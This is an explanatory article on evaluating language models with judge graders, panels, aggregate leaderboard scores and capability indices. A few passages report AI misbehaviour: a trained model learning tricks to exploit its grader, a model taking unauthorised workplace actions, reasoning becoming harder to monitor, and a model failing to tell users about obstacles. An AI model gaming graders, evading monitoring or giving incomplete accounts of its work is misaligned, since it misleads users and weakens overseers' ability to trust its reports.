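To repair the grader, OpenAI had the judge place each answer on one of six levels, ranging from the exact concept to an unrelated one. The level determined 90% of the score, and similarity of wording determined the other 10%. OpenAI also added worked examples, but one contradicts the new rules. Leaving out "acute" should lower the score by 0.05, but the example that compares "pancreatitis" with "acute pancreatitis" gives 0.843 instead of 0.793. The judge also has to work out the edit distance between the two texts, which code can calculate exactly. A multi grader could have used code to score the wording and the judge to score the medical meaning.

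After training with the repaired grader, the model averaged 0.72 on 100 test cases, compared with 0.67 for the original o4-mini. This gain is weak evidence of better medical answers, because the same grader produced both the training rewards and the test scores. OpenAI had also used o3, another of its models, instead of doctors to check the grader, though it recommends expert reviewers for real products.

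OpenAI recommends comparing the grader's scores with expert ratings, which can reveal this problem. The experts have to rate new outputs from the trained model, since its older outputs won't contain the new tricks. A multi grader's component scores can also give an early warning, for example if wording similarity improves but clinical accuracy doesn't.

The same thing can happen without any training. In the earlier example of a judge with 40 borderline replies, random variation gave the pass rate a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If a developer tries 20 equally good prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that prompt will score about three points above the average by luck alone. Retesting it on new cases removes the effect of luck but not a consistent bias, so if the judge favours long answers, the developer may still end up with the prompt that produces the longest ones.

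### Running cheap checks first

By default, Promptfoo runs every assertion on the list, so a developer may pay a judge model to assess the tone of a reply that has already failed a required format check. To avoid this waste, the developer has to run the code checks as a separate evaluation and send only the outputs that pass to the judge models. If 150 of 1,000 replies contain invalid JSON and three judges grade each reply, this cuts the number of judge calls from 3,000 to 2,550.

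Skipping the remaining graders after a failed check is safe only if that check can fail the test case by itself. Under a weighted average, the missing grades would have changed the score. Skipping also changes what the tone score measures, because it covers only replies with valid JSON. If a new version fixes the JSON in the 150 replies that used to fail, and those replies are ruder than average, the tone score will fall even though no reply became ruder. To compare tone between versions, a team should grade the same test cases for both.

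Promptfoo also suggests using a cheap judge for every output and an expensive one for failures, borderline cases and high-risk requests. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Their cheap judges were two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Ordinary judge models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate than they were in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

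When the cheap judge was unsure, the researchers passed the case to an ordinary judge. On most of the nine datasets, this matched the best ordinary judge for less than half its cost. When the ordinary judges read a whole rubric at once, which is cheaper, the saving was that large on only four datasets.

The combination hardly improved accuracy. With the fast, lower-priced judges as the second stage, it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off for "unsure". One reason is that the judges made the same mistakes. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

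### Why extra judges add less than their number suggests

Shared mistakes also limit judge panels. The earlier calculation, in which three judges with 90% accuracy reached 97.2% by voting, assumed independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real judges depart from that assumption. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people.

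To express the overlap as a number of independent votes, Kohli used this formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Three judges would be equivalent to about 1.7, and no number of judges could exceed 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

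The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

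The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two similar datasets it beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But a team needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The average judge in Kohli's main test was right only about 67.5% of the time, so a panel is better than a judge picked at random. A team with enough labels may do as well with one good judge at a ninth of the cost. Rao and Callison-Burch also found no clear advantage for panels over the most accurate single judge.

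Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduces the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

Models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used HELM's records of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so this problem may grow as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and the best model alone was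 right on 90.5%, but a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%.

A judge can also share errors with the model it grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for questions the judge got wrong.

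A second grader is therefore most useful when it has information the first one lacks. In the refund case, another judge that reads the same friendly message will probably also conclude that the money is on its way, while a database check will show that it isn't. Before paying for another judge, a team can run it on outputs people have already labelled and count how many of the current judge's mistakes it avoids.

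## Computing one score across many scenarios, and what can go wrong

To rank models on a leaderboard, developers usually combine the metrics from all the scenarios into one aggregate score. Every way of combining them involves choices that can change which model comes first.

### Plain and weighted means

The simplest aggregate is the plain mean of a model's scores:

mean score = (1/S) × Σₛ xₛ

Here S is the number of scenarios and xₛ is the model's score on scenario s. Stanford CRFM (2025) uses this method for HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard with five scenarios: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level reasoning), IFEval (following instructions), WildBench (conversation) and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics).

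A weighted mean lets some scenarios count more than others, with the same formula used to combine several graders' scores on one test case. A plain mean is also a choice of weights, because it weights every scenario equally. GPQA has 448 test cases and MMLU-Pro has 1,000, but each counts for 20% of the HELM Capabilities score. If Stanford CRFM had averaged over all 3,989 test cases instead, GPQA would have counted for 11%.

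Scenarios with a wider spread of scores also have more influence on the ranking, even when all scenarios have equal weight. HELM's long-context leaderboard averages five scenarios with very long inputs. Scores on HotPotQA, a question-answering test, range from 0.35 to 0.70, so it can add up to 0.07 to the gap between two models' mean scores. ROUGE-L scores for summaries of novels range from 0.110 to 0.176, so that scenario can add at most 0.013. Llama 4 Scout had the highest ROUGE-L score but ranked eighth of 11 models overall.

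### Putting a judge's score and a pass rate on one scale

Before averaging, developers have to put all the scores on the same scale. The usual formula is:

rescaled score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

HELM Capabilities rescales the scores for WildBench, where three judge models rate each answer from 1 to 10. Stanford CRFM maps 1 to 0 and 10 to 1, so an average rating of 7 becomes 6/9 ≈ 0.67. The other four scenarios report accuracy, which already runs from 0 to 1.

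The ranges now match, but a score of 0.67 from the judges doesn't mean the same thing as getting 67% of exam questions right. One point on the judges' scale counts as much as 11 percentage points of accuracy only because the scale has nine steps.

Suppose model P answers 60% of exam questions correctly. A judge gives half of its written replies a 10 and the other half a 6, for an average of 8. Model Q answers 70% correctly, and all its replies get a 7. Their aggregate scores depend on how the developer converts the judge's ratings:

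| Conversion of the judge's ratings | P's mean score | Q's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Map 1–10 to 0–1, as HELM does | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Map 5–9, the range of averages among the tested models, to 0–1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Count the share of replies rated 7 or higher | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The third method also makes the result depend on which other models are evaluated. If someone adds a model with an average rating of 2, the range becomes 2–9 and P's lead shrinks from 0.075 to 0.021. HELM's fixed range avoids this problem. The fourth method gives both metrics the same unit, the share of acceptable outputs, so it is probably the easiest to defend if the team can justify its threshold. However, any threshold hides differences among the replies that pass.

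### Mean win rate

Mean win rate avoids the problem of scales by counting only which model did better on each scenario:

mean win rate = (1/S) × Σₛ (number of other models beaten on scenario s) / (M − 1)

M is the number of models. A mean win rate of 0.67 means the model beats two thirds of the others, on average across scenarios.

The weakness of this method is that a model's score depends on the other models it is compared with. In the example below, model B beats model A on two of three scenarios. Models C and D are then added to the leaderboard, scoring between A and B on the first scenario and below both on the others.

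| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Plain mean | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | – | 0.44 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | – | 0.11 |

With only A and B, B leads by a mean win rate of 0.67 to 0.33. With four models, A beats all three others on the first scenario and two of the three on each of the others, so its mean win rate is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3 ≈ 0.78. B still comes last on the first scenario and first on the other two, so its rate stays at 0.67. A now leads, even though neither model's scores have changed. The plain mean of the scores puts B first in both cases.

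### Perlitz and colleagues' test of HELM

The same thing happened with HELM's own results. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that the top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL, switched places depending on whether the comparison included a weaker model, Cohere Medium. They expect this to be common, because companies often release a model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest one but do slightly worse at everything, so it gains extra wins over them. A developer could exploit this by submitting many slightly worse copies of its model.

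The researchers also tested how much HELM's ranking of 37 models depended on its choice of scenarios and test cases. They drew a random sample from HELM's 16 core scenarios, with repeats allowed, recalculated the ranking, and did this 1,000 times. They did the same with the 40 datasets that make up the scenarios and with the individual test cases.

Perlitz and colleagues found that the choice of test cases made little difference to HELM's overall ranking, which stayed nearly the same with only a tenth of them. The choice of scenarios mattered much more, and a different but equally reasonable set could easily have changed the ranking, including which model came first. Neighbouring models often swapped places even with all the test cases, but models two places apart did so less than 5% of the time with only a quarter of the computation. They concluded that it was pointless to discuss which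 model was best on HELM at the time.

Grouping datasets into scenarios made the ranking less reliable. Pairs of top models swapped places 22% of the time with HELM's groups and 14% of the time when each dataset counted separately. Grouping can also change which model wins. If model A wins on two datasets and model B wins on two others, they are tied. But if A's two datasets count as a single scenario, B wins by two scenarios to one.

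Missing results can distort the ranking too, because HELM left them out of a model's average. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios averages 0.6. If its developer never submits the third result, the average rises to 0.9, ahead of a model with a win rate of 0.8 on all three.

Replacing mean win rate with a plain mean would stop weaker models from changing the order of stronger ones, but the ranking would still depend on the choice of scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats HELM's scenarios as a sample from a larger pool of equally valid ones. The uncertainty from sampling scenarios matters much less if a company has chosen them to match the exact tasks it needs.

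### Why HELM changed its method

HELM's developers chose mean win rate for their smaller leaderboard, HELM Lite, in late 2023, although they knew that it can't be interpreted without knowing which models are in the comparison. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues considered a plain average, which is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the other models. But the leaderboard used different metrics for different scenarios, including exact match, F1 and BLEU, and they thought it dubious to average them.

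Stanford CRFM switched to mean scores with HELM Capabilities in March 2025, saying that mean win rate depends on the set of models and that tiny differences in scenario scores can reverse ranks. The objection to averaging was also weaker for HELM Capabilities, because four of its five scenarios reported accuracy. The same is largely true of HELM Arabic, released in December 2025, which also uses mean scores and consists mostly of exam or multiple-choice benchmarks.

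HELM's long-context leaderboard, from September 2025, averages metrics that are much less alike. They include exact match, ROUGE-L and a text-similarity score for MRCR, which tests whether a model can find and repeat a particular passage from a long conversation. The table compares the top five models' published means with two alternatives calculated from the same scenario scores. The rescaled mean is the average after each scenario's scores are rescaled so that the lowest of the 11 models gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The mean win rate counts a tie as half a win.

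| Model | Published mean | Rescaled mean | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 (1st) | 0.940 (1st) | 0.92 (1st) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 (2nd) | 0.699 (2nd) | 0.65 (5th) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 (3rd) | 0.689 (5th) | 0.70 (3rd) |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 (4th) | 0.692 (3rd) | 0.67 (4th) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 (5th) | 0.690 (4th) | 0.72 (2nd) |

GPT-4.1 comes first by every method, but the order of the next four models depends on the method. GPT-4.1 mini drops from second by either mean to fifth by mean win rate, while Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second.

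Win rates are also sensitive to tiny differences in scores, as MRCR shows. GPT-4.1 scored 0.214, just behind Maverick at 0.215 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.216. If it had scored 0.217, it would have beaten nine of the ten other models instead of seven, raising its mean win rate by 0.04 but its mean score by less than 0.001.

### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't rule out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to leaderboards by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. A method that uses only each task's ranking of the models can't meet all of these conditions:

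- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- No single task always decides the order.
- The method produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Mean win rate breaks the second condition, as the example with C and D showed. Deciding each pair of models by majority vote meets that condition but can produce a circle instead of a ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a real case from HELM's results on formal logic questions, with metrics as the voters:

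| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Answer length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore loses to one of the others on two of the three metrics.

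The theorem doesn't apply to the plain mean, which uses the size of each difference as well as the order. Adding a model leaves every other model's mean unchanged. But a plain mean makes sense only if a difference of 0.1 matters equally on every scenario, and mean win rate avoids that assumption. Developers therefore have to choose between assuming a common scale and letting each model's score depend on which other models are included.

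The theorem guarantees only that some possible set of results will cause trouble for a method based on rankings, not that any particular leaderboard is unstable. Gordienko and colleagues looked for such trouble in HELM's results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found circles in 51 subjects. When they averaged each model's ranks across metrics, which gives the same order as mean win rate, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. These figures count subjects in which a search found at least one problem, so they don't show how often a typical comparison would go wrong.

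Gordienko and colleagues also identified patterns of results that prevent circular rankings. In one, the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. For example, if the models run from small to large, the smallest may rank highest on speed and the largest on accuracy. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model can't reverse the order of two others. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, all 57 subjects fit this pattern. A leaderboard's developers can check for it before they choose a method, though they may have to check again when they add a model.

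### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt tested 18 benchmarks to measure how unstable leaderboards are, which Arrow's theorem doesn't do. Seven average scores and eleven, including versions of HELM, use win rates. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the model rankings differ between tasks. They then looked for changes that should be irrelevant but disturb the overall ranking as much as possible.

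The irrelevant change was adding weaker models for benchmarks that use win rates, and replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones for benchmarks that average scores. If half the labels are random, models can differ only on the other half, so the gaps between their scores shrink by about half. Their order on that task should stay the same, but the task has half as much influence on the average. Randomizing labels therefore tests how much a ranking depends on the tasks' weights.

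Benchmarks with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. On a plot of diversity against stability, none did better than the straight line between a benchmark that repeats a single task, which is perfectly stable, and one whose tasks rank models at random.

Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. If model A beats model B on every task, B can't pull ahead in a weighted mean with positive weights, or on win rate when other models are added. Their order can change only when tasks rank them differently, and a benchmark whose tasks all rank models the same way hardly needs more than one task. Zhang and Hardt searched for the worst case, so everyday changes to a leaderboard will usually have smaller effects. Their results are a good reason to check rankings under several sets of weights, but not to remove tasks whose rankings differ from the rest.

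Developers can also distort a ranking on purpose. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training a model on a benchmark's own datasets as a form of election manipulation. A gain of 20 points on one of five scenarios raises a plain mean by four points. On HELM Capabilities, that would have moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite from sixth place, with 0.642, to first. On a leaderboard that uses mean win rate, the benefit depends on how many models it overtakes in that scenario. With five scenarios, the mean win rate can rise by at most 0.2, but where scores are close together, a gain of one or two points may be enough to pass most competitors.

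### Error margins on an aggregate score

Even without manipulation or a change of method, a small lead may be due to chance. The most familiar source of error is the limited number of test cases. If the scenarios use separate test cases, the standard error of a plain mean is:

SE = (1/S) × √(Σₛ SEₛ²)

The standard error of a pass rate p from n test cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest when p is 0.5, so an upper limit can be calculated from n alone. For HELM Capabilities, the 95% margin on a mean score is at most about ±0.016. The top two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.679) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.674), differ by 0.005, which is less than that margin.

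Comparing two models requires the margin on their difference:

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

ρ is the correlation between the models' results on the same test cases. It is usually positive because most models do badly on the same questions, and a positive ρ narrows the margin on the difference between their scores. With a ρ of 0.5, that margin is still up to ±0.016, about three times Gemini's lead. A team can calculate ρ exactly if it has both models' grades for every test case, and HELM publishes the responses. The ten-model table in Stanford CRFM's announcement gives no margins, so readers could easily take the 0.005 gap as a real difference.

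A second source of error is the choice of scenarios. A team can estimate it by measuring how much the difference between two models' scores varies across scenarios. On the long-context leaderboard, GPT-4.1 mini's leads over Gemini 2.0 Flash on the five scenarios are −0.030, 0.090, −0.050, 0.009 and −0.008. The average is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.054, so the standard error is 0.054 / √5 ≈ 0.024. With only five scenarios, the multiplier for a 95% margin is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of ±0.067, about 30 times the average lead.

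This second margin matters for claiming that GPT-4.1 mini is better at long inputs in general, while the first kind is enough for a claim about these five scenarios alone. The second margin is only a rough guide, because its calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of long-context tasks, which they aren't.

Neither margin accounts for differences in prompts and grading. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat DeepSeek v3 on MMLU-Pro by 0.729 to 0.688 in HELM's results, but lost by 0.703 to 0.759 on MMLU-Pro's own leaderboard. HELM used a sample of 1,000 questions, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. The margins also leave out consistent judge bias, which can affect WildBench and Omni-MATH because both use judge models.

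Mean win rate has no equally simple formula, because a change in one model's score can affect every other model's. A team can instead estimate the margin by resampling, much as Perlitz and colleagues did:

1. Draw a random sample of test cases from each scenario, with repeats allowed, and use the same sample for every model.
2. Recalculate all the scenario scores, win rates and ranks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
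4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's ranks.

The team can also resample the scenarios to include uncertainty about them. If two models' ranges overlap heavily, it makes more sense to call them tied or test the difference directly than to rank one above the other. The *HUMAINE* leaderboard from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, compares 27 models and shows each model's expected rank with an interval around it.

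More test cases reduce only the first kind of error, and there are cheaper ways to reduce it than running every question. In 2025 Stanford CRFM added adaptive testing to HELM, which picks the questions that reveal most about a particular model. It uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A very easy or very hard question reveals little about a model's ability, because the result is nearly certain in advance. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, adaptive testing estimated the model's ability more accurately than the same number of random questions. Perlitz and colleagues reduced computation even more, by a factor of up to 200, by testing weak models on only a few cases and reserving the full set for those near the top. Ranks changed only slightly. Developers could use the saved computation to add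 scenarios, which would probably improve the ranking's reliability more than extra test cases would.

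## Why results are reported dimension by dimension, and the case for a single index

Even an aggregate score with a small margin of error can leave out what a reader needs to know. The machine-learning researcher Raschka reports that one model, Mistral Large 4, scored 26.0 on a well-known capability index. That total is the average of four equally weighted category scores: 40.6 for office work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning. An accounting firm and a physics laboratory would both see 26.0, but the firm would probably find the model much more useful.

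### HELM's table of scenarios and metrics

Before HELM, most benchmarks measured accuracy and left other qualities, such as toxicity, to specialized datasets. Liang and colleagues wanted to measure every quality in the setting where people would use the model, so they paired each of HELM's 16 core scenarios with seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 resulting pairs (87.5%).

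Accuracy, robustness and fairness correlated strongly across all scenarios, partly because HELM's robustness and fairness scores are themselves forms of accuracy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three. Bias and toxicity were low on average and similar for every model, so they did little to distinguish the models.

But there were exceptions, some of them large. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model, at 72.6%. Its score fell to 38.9% when the inputs were altered by changes such as typos. The two scores average about 56%. A model that scored 56% both times would have the same average but would be a safer choice for a product whose users type carelessly.

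More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but better calibrated on the science questions of OpenBookQA, so knowing a model's accuracy was not enough to work out its calibration.

These models date from 2022, so the figures can't be used to judge current models. They do show that a separate metric can be redundant for most models and still reveal a serious weakness in one.

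### Different users, different weights

An obvious reason to report dimensions separately is that people want different things from a model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, accepts this in its own products. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six indices for different fields of work, which mostly reuse the same tests with different weights. Three of them look like this:

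| Capability | Strategy and operations | Legal | Finance and accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools across business apps | 35% | 5% | 10% |
| Longer office projects | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Knowledge of the field | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Reasoning | – | 15% | 15% |
| Avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Long documents | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Suppose two models differ on only two of these tests. Model X scores 20 points higher on tool use, and model Y scores 20 points higher on avoiding made-up answers. X leads by six points on the strategy and operations index (0.35 × 20 − 0.05 × 20), while Y leads by two points on the legal index (0.15 × 20 − 0.05 × 20).

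Artificial Analysis weights each capability by how often it comes up in real tasks in the field. That is a reasonable starting point, but a rarely used capability can still be important. A lawyer may rarely ask for a case citation, yet a single invented one in a court filing can do more damage than many clumsy summaries. The weights also come from the company, not from a survey of buyers. They show how easily a ranking can depend on its purpose, but a particular law firm might still disagree with the legal index.

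### Failures that an average can offset

Separate reporting also makes it harder to overlook a serious failure when other results are good. AutomationBench-AA, one of Artificial Analysis's tests, guards against this within each task. An agent works through business tasks in simulated apps, and code checks the final state. If the agent breaks a guardrail, meaning a condition it had to leave intact, it gets zero for that task however many objectives it completed.

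The protection weakens once the result goes into an index. AutomationBench-AA has a weight of 5% in the company's main index, so a model that broke a guardrail on every task would lose at most five points out of 100. It could make up that loss by scoring about 33 points higher on a coding test with a weight of 15%.

Some results shouldn't offset each other at all. A model can become better behaved in alignment tests while becoming harder to monitor, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes. OpenAI found its recent model GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data, in realistic workplace tests. But it also reported a trend that might make the model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

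An average of the two results might show an improvement, a decline or no change, depending on the weights. None of these would be much use, because the second result affects how far people can rely on the first. If monitoring gets harder, so does checking whether the good behaviour continues outside the tests.

A later release had similarly mixed results. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports fewer improper workplace actions than with GPT-6 Astra but, in two tests, more failures to mention obstacles. A user who doesn't hear about an obstacle may assume the work is complete. These omissions may be acceptable to a company that always checks its agents' work but not to one that lets them run overnight.

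### Finding what to fix

A developer whose model drops two points on an index can't tell from the total where to look for the cause, but separate scores can narrow the search. TNLG v2's scores on NarrativeQA suggest a problem with altered inputs, and Mistral Large 4's category scores suggest looking at science and coding.

Separate scores can also show that a change helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to separate general ability from benchmark-specific performance in more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used six benchmarks. Models that the leaderboard labelled as using a chat template, a sign of training to follow instructions, had much better specific performance on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark (a coefficient of +1.82), but worse specific performance on MuSR, a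 test of less formal reasoning (−1.03). These effects would partly cancel out in an average of the six benchmarks.

This evidence is observational, so the labelled models may have differed in other ways too. A profile also shows where a model is weak but not why. A low science score could come from missing knowledge, poor use of tools, or a grader that rejects correct answers, as happened with CORE-Bench.

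### Graders of different reliability

When an index combines scores from code and from judge models, readers can't tell from the total how much depends on each. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so they were nearly interchangeable by that measure, but the harshest judge's average score was 219 points below the most generous one's.

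Updating a judge also changed the scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judge models, and the average score shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. That would move a dimension by about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the dimension had a weight of 15%, the index would move by two points without any change in the model under test. With separate scores, a reader could at least see that the whole change came from one model-graded dimension.

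Separate scores don't show how reliable each grader is, though. In HELM Instruct, the judges agreed with people much more closely on harmlessness than on conciseness, but the average scores for the two would look equally trustworthy. Readers also need to see how closely each grader agrees with human ratings on each dimension.

### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

The best-known indices are built more carefully than a plain average of whatever scores are available. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from November 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories. The weights and graders below come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

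| Category | Test | Weight | How it is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Judge models, using rubrics and comparisons |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Code that checks the final state |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Judge model with a rubric |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Software tests and a judge model |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Software tests |
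| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Software tests |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | The benchmark's own grading server |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Judge model |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Judge model with a reference answer |

Judge models therefore grade all or part of the tests that make up 60% of the index. The company chose the judge for HLE-Diamond after checking it against human judgment on an earlier version of that test and on another benchmark.

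AA-Briefcase is the hardest to fit in, because much of its grading consists of comparisons between two models' work. Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, and converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 as 1. The scale is fixed so that GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning has a rating of 1000, which becomes 0.25. A gain of 200 Elo points adds 0.1 to the score and 1.5 points to the index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model would have to pass another 15% of the tasks to add as much to the index. Someone had to decide that these two gains should count equally, and no experiment could show that the decision is right.

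The index also changes often. Artificial Analysis released nine versions in 2026. In August it gave three tests a new judge, and in October it removed four tests and added three. Such updates are necessary when old tests become too easy for models or a judge is no longer available, but they make a score of 40 from June not comparable to a 40 from November.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI, a research group, doesn't choose weights for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as its source, and few models have taken all of them. The index uses a formula from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as:

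expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the Rasch model that HELM uses for adaptive testing, with a slope added and whole benchmarks in place of single questions. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4:

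| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only the benchmark scores. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their shared results on B help put all three tests on one scale. This handles missing results much better than HELM's old method of leaving them out of the average. Epoch AI still requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because more extreme scores give little information.

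The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports every other model's score with a 90% interval. In theory, ten points mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing between scores comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. This is a bigger problem for someone measuring the speed of progress than for a buyer, who mostly needs to know which of two models is ahead.

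A benchmark's influence on the ECI depends on how well it separates models along one shared scale, regardless of how much people value the skill it tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can score, for example, 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

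### The case for one number

The strongest practical argument for an index is that a buyer has to pick a model. Separate scores are enough to decide only if one model is at least as good as its rivals on every metric. Suppose two equally good models are compared on seven independent metrics, the number of categories in HELM. One of them will lead on all seven only about 1.6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁷). In every other case, someone has to weigh the metrics against each other. The publisher can do this with a published formula, which others can criticize. Otherwise each reader has to do it, perhaps hastily and without writing down the weights.

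Long tables also make it easy to quote selectively. HELM's 98 pairs and 30 models produce nearly 3,000 numbers. If two equally good models take 20 independent tests, each will lead on about ten, and each developer can publish a table of wins. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores developers report may be cherry-picked. It tries to limit the effect by running its own tests and adding results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favorable. It doesn't estimate how common cherry-picking is, but developers have an obvious incentive to do it. An index with a fixed list of tests prevents them from choosing which tests count.

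An index can be more precise than its separate tests, because random errors partly cancel out in an average. It can also last longer than a single benchmark, since new tests can replace those on which every model scores near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses a single scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations. Both would be hard to do with dozens of short, separate series of scores.

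All of this is more convincing if the tests largely measure the same thing, because then little is lost by combining them.

### How closely benchmark scores rise together

Different benchmarks rank models in largely similar ways. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Its summary gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, but its more detailed analysis reverses these two figures. In either case, whether two benchmarks shared a category made surprisingly little difference to the correlation.

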